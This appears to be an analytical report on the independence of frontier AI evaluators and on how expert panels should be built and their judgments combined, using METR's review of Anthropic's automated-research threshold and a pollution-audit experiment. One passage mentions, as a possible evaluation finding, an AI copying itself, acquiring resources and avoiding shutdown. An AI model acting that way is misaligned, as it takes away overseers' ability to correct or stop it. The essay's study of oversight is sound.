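The finding about members with several ties is more encouraging for METR, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and so has less reason to favour one of them. But the comparison is limited, because rival drug makers want opposite verdicts on a given drug, while rival AI companies may all want evaluators to interpret danger thresholds loosely.

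### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, people began to ask who the evaluators were. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out METR staff for links to effective altruism and to the companies they would be checking. One of the lead outside investigators of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR.

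METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Neither reply addresses the main concerns of METR's more detailed critics, which are friendship, shared donors and future access.

Even the reply about payment needs a qualification, because AI companies have given METR free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens worth millions of dollars are hard to distinguish from cash. METR needs some of these tokens to inspect the models, much as a food inspector needs samples and doesn't pay for them. But METR also uses tokens for research and engineering, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise.

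The case about shared donors concerns Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at RAND, a research organisation, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the RAND money would end up, but admits having no proof.

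This chain of funding could soften a verdict only if a donor wanted leniency, METR knew it, and METR expected future grants to depend on it. Gyges doesn't show that any of these is true. The social ties are better documented. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

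Bak-Coleman makes a broader argument about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation. The essay maps links among AI companies, charities and evaluators, and finds a repeated pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley, for example, runs the evaluation group Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI, was a fellow at CSET, worked at the philanthropic organisation Longview and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. By Bak-Coleman's account, CSET and the Forecasting Research Institute have also received effective altruist funding, so some of the best-known research on how people assess AI danger comes from the same network as the assessors.

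Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities belonging to investors in BP and Shell funded those companies' inspectors. The comparison raises a fair question about public trust but is less useful for predicting which way the inspectors would lean. Oil investors do not usually fund research arguing that oil may kill everyone, whereas many AI safety donors fund warnings about the technology that made them rich. Neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges identifies a verdict that a tie changed. Bak-Coleman says the argument is about the structure and how legitimate it looks, not any individual's intentions.

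Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026, although its policy allows them.

Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so most of that money comes from employees of a rival. Anthropic staff with shares might gain if OpenAI looked careless, but they may also have donated because they worry about every company's models. The risk would be greater if Transluce assessed Anthropic, because losing 32% of its revenue would put the nonprofit in trouble, and its managers would know that their report might cause that loss.

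The 32% also leaves out some donors with financial ties to developers, because Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave. The figure would therefore exclude someone who left Anthropic in June with valuable shares and donated in July, or a foundation whose backers had invested in Anthropic. Transluce still discloses more than an evaluator that only says it takes no company money.

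### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, bars the company that provides the system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2). It also requires evaluators to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy (section 2.3) and to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4). METR, Transluce and SecureBio are among its early adopters.

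Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, says the AEF-1 standard has many gaps and illustrates them with a hypothetical case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

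The checklist's employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the provider or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. But section 2.4 also includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and a job offer from the company under evaluation surely counts as one.

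Two METR cases show how much disclosure depends on the evaluator. One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR answered "No" to the checklist question but disclosed the talks in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman knows about them. In the other case, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, that report's checklist does not mention the researcher's recent job at OpenAI.

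AEF-1 is also less strict about competitors than about the company being evaluated. Section 2.2 bars that company from controlling the evaluator but does not address control by its rivals, although evaluators must disclose any shares a rival holds in them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their guideline panels. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

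The standard specifically covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, but a brother's shares, a close friend's job or a spouse's board seat would fall only under the general duty of disclosure. That safeguard is weak because it relies on people to recognise their own conflicts without a specific question to remind them.

Bak-Coleman's remaining complaints are that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. Adding a question about donors' stakes could fix the first. The second would remain under any disclosure rule, because an evaluator would still need the company's permission to return. GovAI notes, though, that disclosing conflicts makes possible bias more visible and easier to manage.

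AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes stronger terms for evaluators who work inside companies. It calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. It would rule out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. It would also ban payments that depend on the findings. Fixed fees would still be allowed, though an evaluator paid this way may want the company to hire it again.

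The signatories include independent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also senior staff of Transluce and employees of METR and SecureBio. So evaluators helped promote the conditions that outsiders would use to judge evaluators' independence. This is common in young professions, but it gives outsiders a reason to check the wording, as Bak-Coleman did.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 study, applied AEF-1 to public documents from twelve projects. Because contract terms were secret, the study relied on observable signs of independence and treated a missing disclosure as unreported rather than as proof that no tie exists.

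### Who else could do it?

AI companies and safety officials reply to critics that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to assessing what models can do. Danielle Li's work on grant reviewers gives this defence some support. She found that the reviewers closest to a field favoured it but were also better at recognising good proposals.

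The three alternatives Curi describes have ties or gaps of their own. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, so it also has customers to please. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models, but they are direct competitors. A former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack. Nobody disputes Carmack's technical skill, but one person can't cover biology, cyberattacks and automated research.

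The scarcity of experts explains why an evaluator hires people from AI companies, but not why someone who is discussing a job with a company should help to assess it, or why METR should share a building with company employees. METR could change both practices without losing much expertise. Experts are also scarcer for some tasks than for others. Few people can read the records of a training run and notice what is missing, but many more could judge whether a company's evidence meets a written threshold, including statisticians, auditors and scientists from other fields who have no ties to Anthropic.

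Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap for independent assessments but is unpredictable and too small to support the field. An evaluator that refuses company money therefore depends heavily on the few donors who care about AI risk, many of whom made their money in technology or know people who did.

### Convictions and stacked panels

A panel can be biased even when its members have no financial ties. Panel stacking, for example, means choosing members because of the conclusion they are expected to reach. In 2024, 66 researchers accused an influential international Delphi study on COVID-19 of panel stacking. They reported that at least 35% of the study's core panel had advocated eliminating the virus, and that leading members of campaign groups had taken part. The published study had disclosed almost none of this.

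The critics describe how a panel can be stacked without anyone planning it. A core group with strong views nominates people it respects, who mostly agree with it. The same group may then choose the questions, word the statements and decide what counts as evidence. Anonymous voting rounds can't add the opinions of people who were never invited. The critics also cite evidence that consensus statements written without a systematic review of the research are three to five times as likely to give misleading advice.

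The critics also had convictions, which they declared at length. Five of the 66 had signed the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement that opposed lockdowns for people at low risk. Another had written newspaper articles questioning mainstream views of the disease, and several had advised governments on their pandemic policies. A reader might suspect that some of the critics disliked the study's conclusions before they examined its membership. Their count could still be right, and anyone can check it by looking up who had joined which campaign, but readers have reason to be careful about what the critics infer from it.

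The 35% figure doesn't establish whether the core group was representative, because nobody knows what share of all qualified experts held the same view. The group was badly unrepresentative if that share was 10%, but matched the profession if it was 35%. Even if the view was clearly overrepresented, that would not show that the recommendations were wrong, or that a balanced panel would have rejected them.

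Effective altruism raises a similar difficulty for AI. The movement is well represented among experts on AI risk, but some of them may have joined because their research had worried them. A rule against assessors with strong opinions would exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about the evidence. Convictions are also harder to regulate than shareholdings, which an assessor can sell. Disclosure is more practical. If a panel published each member's estimate of the danger before the work began, readers could see whether the members had started with similar views.

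### METR and Anthropic on the same threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders with unusual access and much-criticised ties reached a conclusion about this threshold that was less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own.

| Date | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
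| August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | Research is significantly faster with AI but probably not yet twice as fast; risk low |
| 5 November | METR's review of that report | Risk was low, but the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's share prospectus | The threshold has been met, on the basis of expected future models |

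Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used a newly revised threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the company's August position, which was less confident than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, attributes the lower confidence partly to tests so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

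METR then saw the private version of the report, along with a lot of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models available on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagrees about the threshold, saying it is plausible that those models had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings, and is quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

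The review drew on METR's larger study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held around fifteen interviews. They took no payment but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. METR estimated that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

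Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. An earlier version of the prospectus had said that the company "may imminently meet" it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the new statement and the system card published a day earlier can both be true, because the statement is about where the company's research is heading and the system card is about a single model. No public evidence shows whether METR's findings sped up the decision.

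This episode offers some evidence against the idea that ties bias METR's findings, though it may not settle the argument. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which would be surprising if friendship with the company's staff had made it lenient. It had also objected in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about risk. Nor does METR seem to have been made alarmist by a shared fear of AI, since it called the risk low. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so the result probably went against their expectations.

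But one case can't isolate the effect of anyone's ties, because the two assessments differed in too many other ways. METR wrote almost three months after Anthropic, when more data existed. They also used different baselines. Anthropic asked how much slower its research would be without AI, while METR's index compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, when AI was already giving some help.

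They may also have disagreed about what counts towards the doubling. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration. If the pace has risen by 90%, AI alone would have raised it by about 72%, which is short of a doubling. Someone who counted the whole 90% would put the company almost at the threshold.

The standards of proof differed too. Anthropic said it did not believe its research had doubled in speed, and METR said a crossing was plausible. A person who put the chance at 35% could agree with both statements. Some of the apparent disagreement may be about how sure an assessor should be before giving an early warning. Neither published verdict includes a probability, so readers can't tell how far apart the two were.

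It is also not obvious which answer Anthropic wanted. A company about to sell shares might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast as before, even if it worried regulators. An assessor who wished to please Anthropic could have favored either answer, so the direction of METR's verdict is weak evidence about whether anything influenced it.

Outsiders can't check the study because Anthropic redacted parts of it. The company said the redactions protect information that could help other AI developers, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. An assessor's outlook can affect a verdict most when the evidence is ambiguous, and readers can't see the ambiguous evidence in this study.

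A company's formal rights over the text don't reliably predict how much it will remove. An October review of another part of the August report gave Anthropic more power, including a veto over publication. Yet Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their review was brief and used only the internal risk report, so it probably contained less that a competitor would want. The November study went much deeper into Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed far more of its evidence.

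A second team could have separated the effect of METR's ties from other influences on its findings. The second team would have needed the same private files in the same weeks, the same definition of the threshold and similar technical skill, but no friends, former colleagues or prospective employers at Anthropic. Even then, two small teams might have disagreed by chance, as panels of doctors with the same mix of specialties do.

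## When does a more varied panel judge better?

A more varied panel judges better when its members make different mistakes, because some of those mistakes cancel out in the average. Variety helps little if everyone errs in the same direction, and a new member who is wildly wrong can make the panel worse. The gain also depends on how the organiser combines the answers. Two common rules, applied to the same seven estimates, can give opposite verdicts on whether a model is dangerous.

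### How mistakes cancel

The error of a panel's average depends on how wrong its members are and how much they differ from one another. If error means the squared distance from the truth, then

panel's error = members' average error − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the panel's mean. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It is a fact of algebra, so it holds for any set of estimates.

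Suppose that 20% of novices can complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and two panels try to guess that figure.

| Estimates | Mean | Members' average error | Spread | Panel's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 66.7 | 2.7 | 64 |
| 6, 12, 30 | 16 | 120 | 104 | 16 |

The members of the scattered panel were less accurate individually, but their average was 4 points from the truth, compared with 8 for the panel that nearly agreed. The guess of 30 offset some of the underestimates.

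*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average also beats a randomly chosen member's answer under many other measures of error, as long as the penalty grows ever more steeply with distance from the truth. But the average can be worse than the best member's answer. In the panel that nearly agreed, the member who guessed 14 had an error of 36, while the panel's error was 64.

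The theorem also doesn't guarantee that adding a different opinion will help. If a fourth person joins that panel and guesses 4, the mean falls to 10 and the error rises to 100. If they guess 100 instead, the mean rises to 34 and the error to 196. Both guesses increase the spread, but they increase the members' average error by more. Only a guess between 12 and 76 would reduce the panel's error. Until the truth is known, an organiser can measure only the spread, and wide disagreement on a panel is no evidence that its average is accurate.

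In the virology trial with 153 novices, for example, superforecasters and virologists both overestimated how many people with AI would succeed, so averaging their forecasts gives a worse result than using the superforecasters' alone. The superforecasters' median forecast was 16% and the virologists' was 40%, but only 5.2% succeeded. The average of the two medians, 28%, is 22.8 points too high, while the superforecasters' forecast was 10.8 points too high.

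### Why a dozen colleagues may count as two

People with the same training tend to be wrong about the same things. If all members are about equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, then a panel of n people is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent members.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 12 members | Worth of 100 members | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
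| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When panel members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding 88 more such people to a panel of 12 helps less than adding one person whose errors are independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that dependence can sharply limit how much a group of sources reveals. A bias shared by the whole profession is worse, because adding more of its members doesn't reduce it at all.

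*Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. It suggests that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. But these figures measure how closely the experts' judgements agree, and experts who are all nearly right will agree too. The correlation between their errors could be much lower, and an organiser can measure it only by asking the panel questions with known answers.

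Correlation between assessors' errors matters when an AI company consults its own staff. According to METR, Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about automated research rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. They worked for the same company and were judging the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their combined judgment was worth about as much as that of 1.9 people with independent errors. Nobody has published the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

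Replacing some members of a single-profession panel with people from another profession can improve its judgment more than adding many members of the same profession. Suppose a panel has six people from each of two professions, and that errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a profession and 0.1 between them. The 12 members are then as accurate together as 2.9 independent people would be, which is better than 100 members of one profession would do. On these figures, the replacement still improves the panel's judgment if the newcomers' typical error is less than about one and a half times that of the people they replace.

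All this assumes that the two professions make different mistakes. Computer scientists and economists gave such similar forecasts of AI progress that mixing them may not improve a panel's judgment much. A panel might gain more from people who use different methods or have seen different evidence.

### When discussion helps

Discussion can destroy the variety an organiser has assembled. In group polarisation, people who start on the same side of an issue become more extreme after talking to one another. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) notes that hundreds of experiments have found such shifts, including towards both greater risk and greater caution. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a Colorado experiment in which liberals moved further left and conservatives further right after discussing three political issues.

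Like-minded groups don't always polarise. One result in the 2017 paper contradicted the standard theories, which predict a shift in every such group, and *The Empty Chair* cites work in which a well-structured discussion made like-minded people less extreme. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) says polarisation typically occurs on questions of judgement rather than on problems with provable answers. When an answer is provable, one person can correct a mistaken majority, according to research summarised in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion*.

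Assessing an AI model involves both questions that a demonstration can settle and questions of judgement. If six assessors think a piece of attack software is harmless and the seventh runs it successfully, the seventh should win the argument. But no demonstration can settle whether a model's help to a novice counts as "significant". On that question, members of a like-minded panel could talk one another into a more extreme verdict, harsher if they started out worried and milder if they didn't.

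Discussion can also make estimates more accurate. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. The participants guessed alone and then discussed some of the questions in groups of four. The average of a group's initial guesses had a normalised error of 1.18, compared with 0.72 for the answers the groups agreed on.

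The best groups broke problems into parts rather than just trading numbers. For example, a group might estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower by comparing it to a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high, and get 350 metres, which is 26 metres too high. In a second experiment, groups told to break problems down in this way did better than groups told to combine their initial guesses. In a third, breaking problems down together helped more than doing so alone.

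A panel estimating the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic could do the same by separately estimating how many people would try, how many would succeed without a model, and how much the model would help. A virologist and a security analyst could then correct different parts of the estimate. The experiment used questions with checkable answers, so it doesn't show that the method works for catastrophes, which lack such answers. Results for other forms of social influence also vary. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helps depends on how much a few people dominate the network and on how the first guesses are distributed.

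Preparation can also improve a discussion, mainly among people who disagree. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 391 online discussions of American policy, each among three people. Some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that prompted them to examine their own reasoning and imagine an opponent's. An AI model then scored the discussions for qualities such as justification and respect, but not for whether anyone reached a correct answer. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than groups whose members had watched an unrelated video or reflected without the chatbot, and the gain came from groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy.

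### What anonymous rounds change

Delphi studies are designed to keep the benefits of discussion while reducing the pressure to conform. In Khodyakov and Chen's *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, 55 people rated 38 items, saw the group's answers, discussed them online and rated the items again. The second answer moved towards the group's median in 28% of 1,846 cases, moved away from it in 19% and stayed the same in the other 53%.

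Two-fifths of the changes moved away from the group's median, which suggests that members weren't just giving in. The larger share that moved towards the median is also weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems, because someone whose first answer was far from the median partly by chance would probably land closer to it on a second try, even without seeing anyone else's answer.

*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information* reports that people follow others substantially more when they see the group's average than when they see individual estimates. A panel organiser who wants to preserve disagreement should therefore show the individual answers.

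Members' improvement between rounds is a poor test of whether the panel has improved. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8. But individual errors can fall without any change in the group's average. If members who guessed 6, 12 and 30 all switch to their average of 16, their average squared error falls from 120 to 16, while the squared error of the panel's average stays at 16.

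Some AI risk studies therefore don't ask for consensus. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts make private estimates with written reasons, then discuss where they differ most. They then estimate again, though they don't have to change their answers, and the organisers combine the second estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also asks experts for the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the truth lies between them. This takes a lot of work. A single ransomware model required 50 such sets of answers from each expert.

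Anonymous rounds did not resolve the main disagreement in the 272-expert Delphi study either. Noetel reports that members' typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", while their probabilities of catastrophe diverged sharply. The paper suggests that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds, might do better.

### Eight weeks with the other side

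Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had already run such a project in April and May 2023, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community recommended people for this concerned group.

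The two sides read background material, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with an opponent, where they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, initial forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
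| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The gap narrowed by about five points, almost entirely because six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, and only some of the others gave a reason related to the arguments. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

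Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. They agreed that very capable AI was coming but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

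The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible events by 2030 that might narrow the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether this would happen would on average shrink a typical gap of 22.7 points by only 1.2. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this is partly expected, since people who could settle most of their dispute with one question would probably disagree less already.

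*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed podcast interviews with prominent AI optimists and pessimists, also concludes that the dispute is mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. Agreement may still be hard to reach, because evidence about the distant future comes slowly. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't reliably change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

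The organisers deliberately chose people who strongly disagreed, so an ordinary panel might converge more. But an organiser who mixes worried and unworried assessors should still expect two opinions at the end, and should decide beforehand how to turn them into a verdict.

### One set of estimates, several verdicts

Suppose seven assessors put the chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 60%. The company has promised extra safeguards if the panel's figure is at least 10%.

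| Rule | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.7% | Extra safeguards |
| Median | 5% | No extra safeguards |
| Majority vote on whether the chance is at least 10% | 3 of 7 say yes | No extra safeguards |
| Weighting by test performance, if the members who said 5%, 10% and 40% earn weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 13.5% | Extra safeguards |
| One serious objection, meaning any estimate of at least 50% | One objection | Further review |

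The mean is sensitive to individual estimates. If the person who said 60% had said 5%, the mean would have been 9.9% and the company would have added nothing. The median would still have been 5%.

That stability can make the median less accurate. When the truth was 20 and the estimates were 6, 12 and 30, the mean had a squared error of 16. The median had a squared error of 64 because it didn't reflect the size of the high guess, which offset the low ones in the mean. But when the fourth member added a wild guess of 100 to estimates of 10, 12 and 14, the median of 13 was much better than the mean of 34. The mean is therefore more suitable when a panel's extreme members may know something, and the median when they are more likely to be careless or confused.

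The rule for combining forecasts would have mattered just as much in the adversarial collaboration. The mean of all 22 final forecasts is a risk of about 12%, while the median is 2.2%, halfway between the highest forecast from a sceptic (2%) and the lowest from a concerned participant (2.4%). Either figure alone would give a reader a poor idea of what the participants thought.

A majority vote on whether the risk exceeds a line gives the same answer as the median when the panel has an odd number of members. *Understanding the world collectively* explains that for such votes to be reliable, members must judge independently and be right more than half the time. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 29% and 15%, so enlarging the panel makes it less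 accurate.

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to panel members who do well on a test. Members answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving a range as well as a best guess. They earn weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they said it would, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. Members who do badly may get no weight.

Weighting people's forecasts by their test scores could work well for predicting the results of uplift trials, because organisers can test people on earlier trials. It is much less promising for predicting catastrophe. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in the forecasting tournament, so weighting by test scores would do little to settle whether 0.12% or 20% is closer to the truth.

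A panel can also give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a die with a star on one side, where three other sides might have stars too. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. A company could see from two such figures how much of the panel's verdict reflects ignorance, but it would still have to decide which figure triggers safeguards.

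### How many objections should it take?

Averaging a panel's judgments can hide a warning raised by the only assessor who noticed a danger. Requiring further review after any serious objection prevents this but produces more false alarms. Suppose each of seven assessors independently has a 30% chance of spotting a real danger and a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless model. This rule would then trigger further review for about 92% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones.

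| Objections needed | Chance of catching a dangerous model | Chance of flagging a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 30% |
| Two | 67% | 4% |
| Four, a majority | 13% | 0.02% |

The majority rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses most dangers because few members notice them. Whether to require one objection or two depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. If 5 models in 100 are dangerous, requiring one objection instead of two catches about 1.2 more of them and raises about 24 more false alarms. Requiring only one is therefore better if missing a dangerous model is worse than about 20 false alarms. If the danger is mass harm, this is easily true when a false alarm leads to a few days of extra testing. It might not be true when a single objection cancels a release, since the cancelled model may also have been useful.

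False alarms increase with the size of the panel. The chance that at least one assessor objects to a harmless model rises from 30% with seven assessors to 72% with 25. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a similar problem, in which any one of several people can act alone and the action may be a mistake. It suggests that each person should consider that others have reached different conclusions. An assessor who alone sees a danger should therefore ask whether colleagues judged the same evidence harmless or never saw it. The objection deserves more confidence if they never saw it.

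The review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a second group of assessors confirms 90% of the real dangers referred to it and clears 90% of the harmless models. The one-objection rule followed by this review catches 83% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. Requiring two objections from the original panel does worse on both counts. But these figures assume that the second group's mistakes are independent of the first group's. If both groups have the same training and see the same evidence, the reviewers are more likely to dismiss a correct warning for the same reason the other six assessors missed the danger.

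## Which selection procedures reduce bias, and what do they cost?

The best-supported way to reduce bias is to stop the assessed organisation from choosing its assessor and to have someone check the assessor's work. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, a package that did both cut false reports by about 80%. Most other procedures, including open calls, quotas and lotteries, have a sensible rationale but little or no direct evidence of how well they work on panels that judge AI. Every procedure adds expense, takes time or sacrifices expertise, and an organiser set on a particular verdict can get around most of them.

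### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even so, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), far less than taking the measurements would.

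Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. At a randomly chosen half of them, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Factories in the comparison group paid about 24,000 on average.
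- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In the comparison group, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings showed compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings did. At factories with assigned auditors, that gap was only about 5 points. Those factories also polluted less by the end of the study, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. An honest report could expose them to the regulator's harshest penalties, which were reserved for the worst polluters.

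Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors. For AI assessors too, the terms they work under may matter more than who they are.

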